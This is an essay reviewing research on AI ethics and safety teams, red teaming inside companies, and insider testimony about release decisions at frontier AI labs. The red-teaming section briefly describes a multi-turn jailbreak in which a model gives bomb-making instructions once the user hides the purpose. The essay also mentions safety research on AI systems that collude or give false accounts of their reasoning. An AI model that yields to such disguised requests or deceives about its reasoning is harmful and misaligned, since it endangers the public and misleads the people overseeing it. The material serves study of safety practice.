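Ethics and safety researchers often study the same topics for different reasons. Ethics researchers tend to want explanations of a model's behaviour so that someone can be held accountable when it fails, while safety researchers tend to want them to prevent the failure. A company deciding whether to release a model needs both kinds of research, because it has to judge whether the model is safe and say who is responsible for that judgement.

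Other topics belong almost entirely to one field. Ethics researchers study how people can challenge an automated decision and how software manages workers. Safety researchers study AI systems that improve themselves, collude with one another or give false accounts of their own reasoning. Safety researchers almost never use participatory methods, in which the people a system affects help design or assess it.

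Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh want the fields to collaborate on shared problems but deliberately don't propose merging the communities. They say a merger may not be feasible because the communities have different priorities and funders, and may not be desirable because separate groups can pursue independent ideas that a forced synthesis would dilute. They also say that finding out whether the communities could be joined would take sociological and anthropological fieldwork, which their methods can't replace. Still, they expect work on common problems to bring people together eventually. Roytburg and Miller would go further by using conference tracks and workshops that require technical and social scientists to write together.

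Shared problems seem the better place for the two fields to start working together. A safety researcher and an ethics researcher can build a better benchmark without agreeing on whether extinction matters more than discrimination. But this approach helps least with risks that only one field studies, including several of those most closely related to loss of control.

Very few papers have attempted this kind of bridging. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a language model score how far each paper engages with the other field and combines ideas from both. It put 95.4% of papers in a category called "disengagement" and only 59 papers in "critical bridging". They describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but any paper that never mentions the other field gets the lowest score. A paper on a faster way to detect corrupted data would get that score even if its writers had not deliberately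 avoided the other field.

The fields also differ in what they accept as evidence. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify 69,290 conference papers from their titles and abstracts. Safety's share of the papers rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, by which time it exceeded the ethics share. They found that 94% of safety papers rely on automated metrics and 11% mention harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Their main concern is racism against Black people, which they argue the prevailing idea of safety excludes; eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race.

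The gap between 11% and 78% results partly from the method. Silva and Oduro defined ethics research as work on harms to people and groups and gave each paper only one label, so a safety paper that focused on such harms would probably have been labelled ethics. The 94% figure is more informative here. If researchers get used to settling questions with automated scores, they may bring that habit to a company's release reviews, where some of the evidence will be a tester's judgement or an account of how people use the model.

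### What researchers think of studying people

Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers about their views on evidence gathered from people. The respondents included 32 technical researchers, 26 sociotechnical researchers, 25 governance researchers and ten who worked on philosophy or ethical theory. They rated methods of studying four risks, ranging from the loss of programming skills to human extinction. Some methods involved people, such as testing employees over time, and others did not, such as running an automated benchmark.

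For serious risks that are already present, sociotechnical researchers rated the human methods 0.74 points higher on a five-point scale, and technical researchers rated them 0.42 points higher. Everyone's preference was about 0.33 points smaller for risks that lie mostly in the future. Together, these estimates imply that technical researchers would see almost no advantage in human methods for a threat like extinction, the kind of risk on which advocates of studying AI laboratories most need to persuade them.

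One method on the extinction list was to interview teams that had deployed powerful AI systems about worrying behaviour they had seen. This is close to what social researchers propose to do at AI companies, although the interviews would cover the model's behaviour rather than how the team decided to release it. The estimates above combine this method with other human methods, so they don't show how useful respondents thought the interviews would be.

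Technical researchers also collaborated less across disciplines. Sociotechnical researchers were held back less than the other groups by uncertainty about how to run human studies and by a preference for existing data. One technical researcher worried that qualitative evidence might be "easier to manipulate" than numbers. Researchers in other disciplines also had doubts about quality, and one governance researcher called existing trials of how people work with AI "really methodologically poorly designed".

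Researchers in every discipline valued human studies more than they practised them, and they especially wanted more studies in real-world settings. They ranked lack of time as the biggest barrier, but lack of money could stop a project. One interviewee had to abandon a $300,000 study after losing a grant, whereas another put the cost of a computational paper at under $1,000. Junior researchers also depend on supervisors who may not see the value of this work. One sociotechnical student planned to "shoehorn in" the topics that mattered while making the doctorate look like ordinary AI research. A theoretical researcher avoided human studies for fear that colleagues would dismiss them as "'woman' research". Interviewees at companies and non-profits often had no formal ethics review to approve such work.

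Removing these barriers risks what Bo and colleagues call "human-washing", where researchers include human participants superficially so that a study appears valid without the rigour to support it. If conferences or funders required human evidence before researchers knew how to collect it, many researchers would add a hasty survey to satisfy the rule. An AI company could do something similar by inviting a sociologist in for a week, keeping them away from any contested decision, and citing the visit as proof of openness.

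About 71% of respondents were academics and only seven worked in industry, which limits how far these results apply to companies. Most recruits came from the annual meeting of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, a conference that exists to bring the two fields together. People who dislike research with human participants were probably less likely to take part, so Bo and colleagues suspect that the real difference between disciplines is larger. Everyone on the team does such research, which gives them an interest in finding that others undervalue it.

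### A safety team on the map

These studies can reveal a good deal about an epistemic culture. Co-authorship shows whom researchers trust enough to write a paper with, and surveys show whose methods they respect. Neither helps much to explain a particular decision. Suppose a company's safety team objects to a release and withdraws the objection three days later. The team may have seen a reassuring test result, run out of time, or learned that the chief executive had already promised a date. A co-authorship map would look the same in each case. It might show people on both sides of the argument as frequent co-authors, and the argument itself might never appear in any publication.

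Researchers could survey staff about whether they had ever withdrawn a safety objection, and why. Enough answers would show how common this is, which observing one meeting can't. But people who gave in because they were tired may remember being persuaded, and confidentiality agreements would stop many from giving details.

The maps could still help a researcher with access to a company decide which people and teams to study. Someone who has moved between a university and a laboratory can compare how the two settle arguments. A team whose members have mostly published with one another would be a good place to look for objections that nobody thinks to raise.

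## Ethics teams and red teams inside technology companies

Most of what researchers know about asking colleagues to delay a product comes from studies of AI ethics teams, also called responsible AI teams. These teams try to keep a company's products from discriminating against people, misleading them or producing harmful content. The main studies don't cover teams that work on catastrophic risk, but both kinds of team have to persuade busy colleagues to give something up now to prevent a harm that may never come.

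### Friendly colleagues and unchanged products

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies, and on about 40 hours of observation at public talks, conferences and webinars in 2022. Four of the interviewees worked on machine learning without any ethics role, and gave some idea of how the rest of a company sees the ethics staff. The researchers approached more than 150 people, many of whom declined because of confidentiality agreements or on the advice of company lawyers. These refusals could bias the results in either direction, because unhappy staff have more reason to talk but also more to fear.

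Ali and colleagues found decoupling, a gap between an organisation's stated policy and what it does, or between what it does and the result it wants. Sociologists have used the idea since the 1970s. For example, a school principal may announce a new teaching method but rarely visit classrooms to see whether teachers use it. Or the teachers may all use it, but nobody checks whether pupils learn more. Ali and colleagues thought AI ethics was especially prone to the gap between practice and results, because fairness is hard to measure and a company that openly ignores its own policy looks dishonest.

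The interviewees rarely met open hostility, and engineers mostly told them they would be happy to help. But the ethics staff lacked support from leaders, who could have given them money, a required place in the development process and the authority to insist on changes. Without that support, they ran into three obstacles.

One obstacle was the pressure to launch. Product managers controlled the time and money, and leaders set launch dates partly to beat investors' expectations. Teams often consulted the ethics staff only after they had trained a model. One interviewee recalled that nobody was antagonistic, but that teams would answer, "we have to get to launch". Another said that sometimes no vice-president would back the ethics team against somebody's launch. A third thought early reviews would cause much less friction and wondered why teams came so late. Teams may have waited because reviewers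 could ask for fewer changes by then.

Another obstacle was the demand for metrics. An intern at a company that made money from users' attention had to find out whether it should slow down parts of its platform to prevent harm. To make the case, his team needed to show that the company would lose more money by doing nothing than by acting, and he never saw evidence that strong. Engineers who were willing to test their models for fairness also wanted a number. "What's the threshold?" they asked one interviewee. "Is it 80%? 85%?" Often neither the law nor the research provided one.

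Frequent reorganisations made both problems worse. The same intern had three bosses in three months and couldn't find out which projects others had already tried. Ethics staff depended on personal relationships to get things done, and each reorganisation could break up relationships they had spent months building.

Some managers barely knew that the ethics staff existed. A director at one large company said he had never needed to consult its fairness team, because the company was "well-managed" and such problems rarely came up. Academics had criticised that company several times for racial bias in its algorithms. Ali and colleagues also asked ten product managers they knew at big technology firms whether their companies had a responsible AI team. Six replied, and only one of them had heard of such a team. The sample was tiny, but these managers made the decisions that the ethics staff needed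 to change.

Raising a concern was personally risky because companies promoted people for meeting launch dates and improving metrics. Anyone who held up a launch was working against their own career and their colleagues'. One man who had started his company's AI ethics work left after realising that if a problem appeared close to a launch, he would have to be the whistleblower, and "there were really no protections in place for me". Interviewees said that the people most committed to the work often came from marginalised groups and faced the most pressure. Many mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google made headlines in 2020.

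NASA's booster engineers at least had a formal review where they could object. Only a few of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed described anything comparable, such as a compulsory assessment at the start of a project that could send a sensitive product to a committee. Those who had such a process usually liked it. Several others cited the formal checks companies already had for security and privacy as the example to follow.

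### The price of influence

Ethics staff did change some products, mostly by being good at office politics. One would ask around about who had the most influence on a team, then make sure that person attended when he presented his results. Another had to message engineers often enough to get an answer but not so often that they resented it. Others built tools easy enough for a busy team to use.

The most reliable way to win a team's support for ethics work was to describe it in other terms. A doctoral student who had worked at several companies learned each team's jargon and rarely said "fairness" or "ethics". She told teams, "I'm here to help you make a better product," which in her experience everyone could support. The prospect of regulation can also persuade managers who don't care about fairness, because they may still want to avoid fines.

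This approach narrows what an ethics team can object to. The team can argue that a speech recogniser that fails for people with certain accents is a worse product, but it can't argue from quality against a product that does what its makers intended and still harms people. Several interviewees described cases in which the right answer was to leave AI out of the feature altogether rather than correct the model. Someone who has gained a team's trust by promising to improve its product will find that hard to recommend.

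Ethics staff spent more time with teams that welcomed them and sometimes gave up on teams that were indifferent or annoyed. This was a sensible use of limited time, but it could mean that they gave the least attention to the products that needed it most.

Ali and colleagues found that some changes were real, and they reject the explanation that companies only pretend to care, often called "ethics washing". Whether a given problem got fixed depended on who noticed it and whom they knew. Stanford HAI (2023), the university institute that had funded the research, published a policy brief on the findings that called for government regulation. Many of the interviewees also wanted regulation, because it would get leaders' attention and give engineers a standard to aim for, though some feared clumsy rules, such as one requiring every platform to collect demographic data about its users. The brief's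 appeal to government makes sense, since the ethics staff had already tried raising problems inside their companies.

### What later studies add

That research describes companies as they were in about 2022. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, August 2026) includes more recent evidence. It reviews 161 studies of people in industry, dating from 2019 to August 2025.

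Researchers found that more practitioners know about responsible AI, that the work has become more professional and routine, and that companies use more toolkits and guidelines. Teams have also begun to involve outsiders such as users and domain experts. However, staff still often lack training and support from their organisations, and general-purpose tools fit particular products badly.

Ethics workers whom nobody has heard of may be less common now, but it is harder to tell whether the products are any better. A company may now follow an ethics policy it used to ignore, but if nobody checks whether the policy's procedures prevent harm, following them may not have improved the results. More forms, committees and toolkits would make the company look more professional whether or not they reduced harm.

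The evidence in the review can't settle this, because most of it is what people told researchers. About two-thirds of the studies used interviews, with 27 participants on average. Only three observed and questioned people while they worked, and two ran controlled experiments. Around 80% included participants from the United States, while nine of the 161 included anyone from Asia. Deng and colleagues want researchers to stop listing known problems and do more long-term and ethnographic work. This is fairly blunt criticism of their own field, since all nine have published studies of this kind. Five of them work at Microsoft, which gives them some stake in how industry is portrayed.

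### Attacking one's own model

Red teaming means attacking one's own model to find its faults before someone else does. The term comes from military exercises in which a red team plays the enemy and a blue team defends. With generative AI, red teamers mostly write prompts designed to make a model produce something harmful. They should find it easier than ethics staff to convince a sceptical manager, because they can show exactly what the model did.

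In *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) found that this often wasn't enough. They interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or closely related work. Some were company staff or contractors, one was a product manager, and five were university researchers. More than half had less than a year's experience. The products they worked on included a shopping platform, a fashion app and a chatbot for psychological therapy, so most of their work was very different from a frontier laboratory's.

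Ren and colleagues describe three ways in which organisations weaken red teaming. The first, resistance, occurs when a red team finds a serious flaw and the organisation refuses to make the change needed to fix it. Eleven participants said that red teaming began only after engineers had built the software, and four said it happened just before release. By then, a fault in the basic design is very expensive to fix.

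The clearest example came from a contractor who tested weather-prediction software. His team first got the system to produce entertaining fake disaster reports, which the leaders thought might help promote the product on social media. Then the team got in through a back door and paused the sensors connected to the AI. The defenders, known as the blue team, could not fix the flaw, which lay in the system's architecture. The leaders were furious and ordered the attacks to stop. "They want the blue team to win," the contractor said. Another contractor recalled that by the fifth day of a test, his boss was hinting that the blue team should win. In the weather case, better evidence made the red team less welcome because the finding was too serious to use as publicity and too expensive to fix.

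Inertia is the opposite problem, in which the red team finds few faults because of how it works, not because the system is safe. Red teamers who know how their colleagues trained a model tend to look for faults where the training suggests they will be, and the defenders have usually looked there too. In another case, a manager told the red team, "Use your imaginations", and to skip any attack already described online because the engineers would have fixed it. By skipping those attacks, the team couldn't check whether the engineers had. A report of few faults from such a team is weak evidence of safety, much as a safe landing was weak evidence that the space shuttle was safe.

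Ren and colleagues call the third dynamic "mediocracy". The organisation finds harms but is willing to address only the worst, and only enough to satisfy a regulator. One outside expert received a list of four or five thousand sensitive terms, compiled by government agencies and monitoring firms, and wrote prompts to test whether a government chatbot would repeat any of them. At a social media company, four people divided up a similar list and discussed nothing beyond the words on it. An engineer at the shopping platform explained that violations were common, so regulators were unlikely to single the company out, and that the safest company would lose customers. The company wouldn't be the least compliant, the engineer said, but "we'll aim to be the second least". If every company reasons this way, each will do slightly more than the one it expects to be punished, and the industry's standard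 could keep falling.

Red teamers also tended to be junior. On one government project, six of them faced a blue team of 17 senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. At the shopping platform, managers gradually gave the job of checking AI-generated pornography to women, whom they considered less likely to quit. In better examples, the team behind the therapy chatbot arranged for a counsellor to see test users who seemed distressed, and one of the contractors used ChatGPT to turn a single piece of misinformation into many convincing versions. His red team, which had been the weaker side, then began to lead the exercises.

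Each of these stories comes from one person, without the boss's version. The keyword lists also reflect Chinese regulation of online content. Resistance seems likely in any country, since it requires only a deadline and a costly fault, but the harms that a "mediocratic" company ignores will depend on what its government punishes.

### What counts as a successful attack

Red teamers also have to decide what harm to look for. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 people who create or reuse the sets of prompts that testers use to attack language models. They chose interviews partly because confidentiality limits fieldwork. Companies keep their red teaming secret, and universities usually do too until they publish.

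Confidentiality seems to have limited the interviews too. Only three of the 16 people invited from industry took part, and 15 of the 22 participants were doctoral students. The results are therefore better evidence about the people who make public test collections than about red teams at AI companies.

Alvarado Garcia and colleagues also argue that interviews show why people make particular choices better than observation does. That is partly true, but people can misremember their reasons, which is why Vaughan checked interviews against documents. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues did something similar on a small scale by reading participants' published work before interviewing them and asking about specific decisions in it.

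Twenty of the 22 participants treated red teaming as a search problem. There are more possible prompts than anyone could try, so the aim is to find as many successful ones as possible. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attacks that get a harmful answer. Nineteen participants tested only single prompts. One who studied longer conversations had found that a model may refuse a direct request for bomb-making instructions but then provide them over several turns if the user hides the purpose.

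It is also hard to tell when an attack has succeeded. One participant noted that a model might answer a question about bombs with instructions that don't work. Another said that only a professional could judge whether an answer about poison gas was accurate. None of the 22 participants had worked with experts outside computer science on red teaming. A high attack success rate could therefore include many useless answers, while testers could miss a model that gives correct advice one harmless-looking step at a time. If the research on tacit knowledge is right, the model that gives correct advice is the greater concern.

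Participants who reused an existing collection of prompts also adopted its categories of harm and rarely questioned them. One complained that a widely used collection listed more than 100 harmful actions but that most were the same few reworded. Many also used another language model to judge the answers because there were too many for people to read. These shortcuts are reasonable, but a model could pass several supposedly different tests that share the same omissions.

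Companies also have some control over who can test their models. One participant's laboratory lost access to OpenAI's models after producing harmful content, which was the purpose of its research.

### Twelve weeks with a small team

*Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) draws on the kind of access that the red-teaming researchers lacked. From June to August 2025, Szymanski joined a three-person team at a private American university that was building a chatbot to give lecturers advice on teaching. She attended the daily meetings, read all the team's messages and documents, and recorded 70.8 hours of observation. She contributed to discussions but tried not to influence the final decisions.

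The team wanted to base the chatbot on real conversations between lecturers and the university's teaching consultants. Recording these might have discouraged lecturers from coming, so the team staged conversations instead, but these were too few and too messy to use. It then built a simulated lecturer, and 18 experts produced more than 130 written dialogues with it. These still weren't enough to train a model, so the team generated 1,000 artificial dialogues based on them. It didn't have time to evaluate the artificial dialogues directly.

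Something similar happened when the team evaluated the chatbot. Experts helped write the criteria in workshops and began grading the chatbot's answers, but found the work tedious. The developers took over, reasoning that they now knew roughly how the experts would judge. They also had another language model score the answers, and adjusted its instructions until its scores came closer to the human ones. The scores could still shift when someone changed the wording, and the technical lead said, "It's kind of a black box."

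The team had started by asking experts for their views but ended up relying largely on its own judgement and a model's. It had a good reason for each step, usually lack of time, and nobody ignored a warning. But an outsider who knew only that experts had written the criteria and graded some answers would have overestimated how much the evaluation relied on expert judgement. Readers of a company's published test results could easily miss this kind of gradual substitution, and the people responsible might not think to mention it in an interview.

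The developers also paid less attention to criteria on which nearly every answer got a perfect score. This made sense when they were comparing two models, because both would score about the same on such a criterion. A safety team that did the same might drop a test just before a new model would have failed it.

This access was possible because the team was small, it had no commercial secrets to protect, and the experts trusted the university. The experts said they would have been less comfortable helping a for-profit company. The stakes were also low, since the worst likely outcome was bad advice about teaching. The study ended before anyone put the chatbot into use, so Szymanski never saw a decision to release it. A frontier laboratory is far larger, and six hours a week would cover very little of it. But a company could let a researcher follow a single evaluation team on similar terms,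 with a confidentiality agreement and a review of the manuscript for trade secrets.

### Which findings apply to catastrophic risk

Nearly all this evidence concerns bias, harmful content and ordinary product quality, so applying it to catastrophic risk requires inference. That inference is safer when the cause of a problem depends little on the type of harm.

When a red team tests a model only after months of training, a serious finding is expensive to act on, whether it concerns racism or nerve agents. Ren and colleagues recommend bringing red teams in much earlier. This would help less at a frontier laboratory, because nobody can test a model's most dangerous abilities before the model has them. A limit agreed in advance, like the error budget that website engineers use, may help more there.

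Inertia should also apply, perhaps more strongly. People who helped train a model will share assumptions about where it might fail, whatever kind of failure they are looking for. Outside evaluators may correct this less than they would for a shopping app, because the AI safety community is so close-knit.

The demand for metrics will probably take a different form for safety teams at frontier laboratories. Unlike the ethics staff, they have tests for dangerous abilities and written policies that specify which results require action, so an engineer who asks for the threshold may get an answer. But no one can show that a delay prevented a disaster. A laboratory could run every test its policy requires, act on each result and still not know whether it had made a catastrophe less likely. This kind of decoupling is harder to spot than a broken promise because the people involved are doing what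 they said they would do.

The biggest difference between ethics staff at technology companies and safety researchers at AI laboratories is probably status. It is hard to imagine five out of six product managers at Anthropic never having heard of its safety researchers, or a frontier laboratory leaving its red teaming to four interns. Many safety researchers are respected engineers, and the chief executives of some laboratories have warned publicly about catastrophe. But ethics staff were often well liked and still couldn't delay a launch. A famous researcher who can only give advice is in a better position than they were, but not a completely different one. The departures of safety staff from frontier laboratories suggest that respect hasn't always been enough.

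A safety team's status can also depend on its company's position in the market. The engineer at the shopping platform told Ren and colleagues that market leaders such as Microsoft were able to emphasise security, while companies trying to catch up only wanted to avoid mistakes. If that is right, a safety team could have influence while its company is ahead and lose much of it when a rival releases something better. A study done while the company was ahead would then overstate the team's influence.

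Safety researchers may have less to lose by speaking up than the ethics staff did, since several rival companies may want to hire them. But researchers who believe their presence makes the company safer also have a reason to avoid fights that might get them dismissed, and that reason is stronger when they think the stakes are enormous. Only research inside these companies could establish whether they object less often as a result.

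The ethics staff's best argument, that their work improves the product, may work badly for catastrophic risk. Preventing bias or offensive answers often does make a product better, and customers notice when a company fails to do it. But the ability to work out why a biology experiment failed makes a model both more useful to honest scientists and more dangerous if misused. A safety team that wants to restrict that ability has to ask for a product that is worse for at least some customers, so it can't present the request as quality control.

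## Fieldwork, interviews and insider testimony from frontier laboratories

Hardly any of the ethics staff and red teamers in those studies worked on the most capable models. Outsiders have much less first-hand evidence about the people who do. A few have given interviews to academics, and an anthropologist is writing up fieldwork among Bay Area AI researchers. Most of the other first-hand evidence comes from people who resigned, signed a letter or talked to a reporter.

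### What 25 researchers expected

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about what would happen if AI systems began to do AI research. Seven of the researchers worked at frontier companies, four had previously worked at one, and most of the others were academics. Two earlier interview studies of the subject had only eight and five participants.

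Seventeen of the 25 interviewees described much the same path, in which models would become very good at programming, then handle parts of a research project, and eventually run whole projects alone. Twenty counted this among the most severe and urgent risks from AI, usually because it would speed up all the others. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could keep improving itself.

Researchers at the companies mostly saw a clear route to automated research, whereas academics more often thought it needed a breakthrough. The company researchers all said they discussed the subject regularly at work, and one was impressed by how openly the leaders raised it. Academics described a culture in which scepticism earns respect and talk of an intelligence explosion can make someone look like a crackpot. One doctoral student thought the language models of the day couldn't come up with groundbreaking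 ideas. That may have been true, but little more than a year later *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that a mathematician at Anthropic had used an unreleased model to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The insiders seem to have judged the direction of progress better, but that doesn't show they are good judges of how well their own companies handle the danger. Participants also pointed out that believers tend to join the companies, so working at one may not be what convinced them.

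The participants disagreed about "red lines", limits that should trigger a strong response from developers or governments if a model crosses them. A precise limit, such as a score on a particular test, can stop reflecting the danger it was chosen to represent. A broad ban on self-improvement is hard to apply, since even ordinary programming tools optimise code. One company researcher thought checking compliance would be "a nightmare". Several sceptics preferred compulsory reporting, and participants also wanted outsiders to see more of how companies use models internally. If they are right, governments would benefit from knowing what happens inside companies even before anyone agrees on limits.

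Only two of the 14 main questions were about organisations: whether companies would release such models, and whether colleagues talked about them. Nobody had to describe how their company had reached a particular decision, so the interviews reveal much more about what these researchers expect than about how they work.

### How many expected secrecy

Field and colleagues give two figures for how many participants expected companies to keep research-capable models to themselves. The figure in the abstract is 17 of 25 (68%). In the results, 20 participants gave a clear enough answer to classify. Ten of these (half) expected internal use, four (a fifth) expected public release, and six had mixed views.

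The paper doesn't explain the difference. The wording may account for some of it, because the abstract counts people who thought such systems would be "increasingly reserved" for companies or governments. That could include someone who expected a company to sell a weaker version and keep the best one, even if the results classed that view as mixed. But adding all six mixed answers gives only 16, one short of the abstract's count. The method may also have contributed, because Field identified the themes by hand, without a second person to check them, but used Anthropic's model Claude to sort the transcripts into categories for the charts. Ten is the safer number for those who plainly predicted secrecy.

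The abstract also makes stronger claims than the results on other points. It lists concentration of power among the most frequent concerns, but this came up in six transcripts, while the fear that society would adapt too slowly came up in 17. The abstract also says that almost all participants favoured transparency. The results include no count that supports this, though they do report that five participants clearly preferred transparency to fixed limits, which is a narrower claim.

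Non-response could distort the share much more. The team invited 182 researchers and 25 took part, a rate of 13.7%. If exactly half of the 182 expected secrecy, and they were twice as likely to accept as the others (18.3% against 9.2%), the team would have interviewed about 17 people who expected secrecy and eight who didn't. The share in the interviews would have been 68% when the true share was 50%. If people who expected secrecy were instead half as likely to accept, perhaps because their employers discouraged it, the same 17 out of 25 would imply a true share of about 81%. At the extremes, the true share would be 9% if none of the 157 people who weren't interviewed expected secrecy, and 96% if all of them did.

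Nobody knows whether there was any bias, or which way it ran. The 182 weren't a random sample of the field either. Ten of the 25 participants came through recommendations and contacts from the MATS training programme, which also funded the study. The interviewers asked people to suggest colleagues who might disagree with them, which probably helped. But with only seven current company researchers, one of them changing their mind would move that group's share by 14 percentage points.

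Participants who expected secrecy mostly cited competitive advantage (12 transcripts) and the shortage of computing power (ten). In ten transcripts, participants cited the need for revenue as a reason to expect the opposite. A startup founder argued that companies that had to raise another $20 billion every year could hardly hold back their best product.

By November 2026, according to Mills, Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and staff were debating whether to keep future models internal permanently. The staff's main worry was that the companies couldn't control these models, which was not among the common reasons that participants in the 2025 interviews gave for holding models back. Participants may have correctly predicted that companies would hold models back but missed one of the causes. The companies may also have several reasons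 for doing so, with worried employees talking most about safety.

### An ethnography in progress

Spencer Kaplan, a doctoral student in anthropology at Yale, has come closer to watching this work. The Wenner-Gren Foundation agreed to fund his project in April 2024 and summarises it in *Spencer Marc Kaplan*. He planned to interview AI researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area and spend time with them at work and outside it. He wanted to know how two visions of the future, one in which humanity flourishes and one in which AI destroys civilisation, affect what they build.

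By March 2026 he had spent time in a startup that makes AI agents and in an AI safety lab, according to *Introducing our 2026 Interns!* (2026), an announcement from the Social Media Collective, the Microsoft research group he was about to join. The announcement names neither organization, and "AI safety lab" could describe a small non-profit, so he may not have worked inside a frontier company.

NYU's *Spencer Kaplan* describes a dissertation about people who build capable AI systems and often describe them as beyond comprehension and control. The dissertation examines how they study and deploy these systems using techniques from the human sciences and from managing human workers. This could reveal a good deal about safety testing, because a team that borrows a method from psychology may also borrow assumptions about people that don't hold for a model.

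None of this has yet produced published findings about AI laboratories. The articles listed by NYU and in Foresight Institute's *Spencer Kaplan* are about blockchain, finance and the Burning Man festival. The public descriptions of the project do not state the terms of his access, such as whether he did any work for his hosts, what he promised to keep confidential, and whether they can review his text. Readers will need these details to judge the finished ethnography, since a host with a veto could remove the arguments that outsiders most want to see.

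Ethnographies can also take too long to publish. Gusterson's book on Livermore came out nine years after he moved there. An AI ethnography that took as long would describe models nobody uses any more, although a group's habits of argument may outlast several generations of models.

Researchers can do some fieldwork without a company's permission. The writer Jasmine Sun goes to the AI community's parties in San Francisco and interviews people from its different factions, as 80,000 Hours said when introducing her on its podcast. This is a good way to learn what people believe, but it doesn't let a researcher observe a company's internal work, such as release reviews.

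### What people say when they leave

Former employees' statements are more direct. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team on controlling AI much smarter than people, wrote when he left in May 2024 that safety had taken second place to products and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance there, left that spring because he lost confidence that the company would act responsibly. William Saunders told a US Senate subcommittee in September 2024 that for long periods hundreds of OpenAI's engineers could have bypassed its access controls and stolen its most advanced models.

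Saunders's statement is easier to check than Kokotajlo's. Saunders described a fault that either existed or didn't, while Kokotajlo made a judgement about character, on which two honest people could disagree after seeing the same events.

Confidentiality agreements make insider testimony more general. Kokotajlo refused to sign an exit agreement that would have barred him from criticising OpenAI, although he risked losing his equity. He and Saunders then joined current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind in a public letter asking for protection from retaliation. The South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* reports their complaint that broad agreements stopped them from voicing concerns outside their companies. A person under such an agreement may feel free to say that safety came second, but not to give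 the details that a study of release decisions needs, such as which test a team skipped and who decided to skip it.

*Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 reached more than 100 million people overnight. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He complained that their safety work was inadequate given the pressure around it, and that researchers who saw the danger carried on because they expected a rival to move faster if they stopped. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that he did not call the safety work fake.

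Coxon seems to have given up money to say this. *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that he left two months before his stock options would have vested. More unusually, people who stayed at the company agreed with him in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a post on a personal blog, reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

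This makes it hard to dismiss Coxon as a disgruntled exception. But he and Hubinger agreed on how dangerous the race is, and people can share that view without having seen a release decision go wrong. Coxon's job was to train models, not to clear them for release.

Former employees as a group will usually give a darker picture of a company than current staff. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, 100 of whom think it is reckless. If half of those 100 leave, along with a tenth of the other 900, then 50 of the 140 leavers (36%) think the company is reckless, compared with 50 of the 860 who stay (about 6%). The share before anyone left was 10%, so a researcher who interviewed only leavers would greatly overestimate the original level of concern, and one who interviewed only current staff would underestimate it. The departures would also leave fewer people inside the company to object.

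Ivan Vendrov's memoir of Anthropic from October 2022 to May 2023 provides everyday detail that resignation posts lack. He joined when about forty people worked in the office, expecting to help decide how the company would put its models to good use, but found that it had mostly decided already. It would sell models for dull work such as customer support, use the revenue to raise more money, and train bigger models. He doubted this plan but couldn't win the arguments, and he thought his colleagues were brilliant and the leaders very responsive to criticism. He concluded that he should work harder and find better arguments. In his telling, nobody silenced him, so an observer looking for suppressed objections could have attended every meeting without noticing any.

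He warns that the memoir is "not a description of 'what Anthropic is like'". He published it more than three years later, on the same day as his essay *Anthropic are the Good Guys* (Vendrov, 2026), in which he recalls a "fear-greed complex" that had paralysed him at the company. That view may have affected which scenes he remembered. The few lines he quotes from his journal are better evidence, because he wrote them at the time. He wrote "I guess this is what a high performance environment looks like" after his manager told him to work longer hours if he wanted to fit in the projects he believed in.

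An account by the journalist Kevin Roose from around the same time partly supports Vendrov. Roose wrote that dread was "a dominant theme" of his conversations at Anthropic (quoted in Willison, 2023). Vendrov remembers someone saying at lunch that they were all there because they were worried about existential risk. A teammate replied that some of them just wanted to build cool things, and an awkward pause followed. Both accounts suggest that worry was widespread, but a visiting journalist was probably less likely to hear the teammate's view.

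### Letters and leverage

On 28 July 2026, employees of several AI companies published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 signatories that day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reports that they wanted the US government to help build tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary.

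Senior executives, including Amodei, also signed the letter, and OpenAI issued a statement of support, which thezvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. An employee therefore risked little by signing, and someone who expected never to need the tools could still sign honestly. The letter shows that concern about the pace of AI was respectable at these companies, but it is much weaker evidence of how far staff disagreed with their leaders.

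A letter about military use is better evidence of disagreement between employees and their companies. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that nearly a thousand people urged their companies to resist pressure from the US military to loosen limits on its use of AI. The companies were reportedly negotiating a contract on terms Anthropic had refused, so the signatories were opposing a deal their employers might want.

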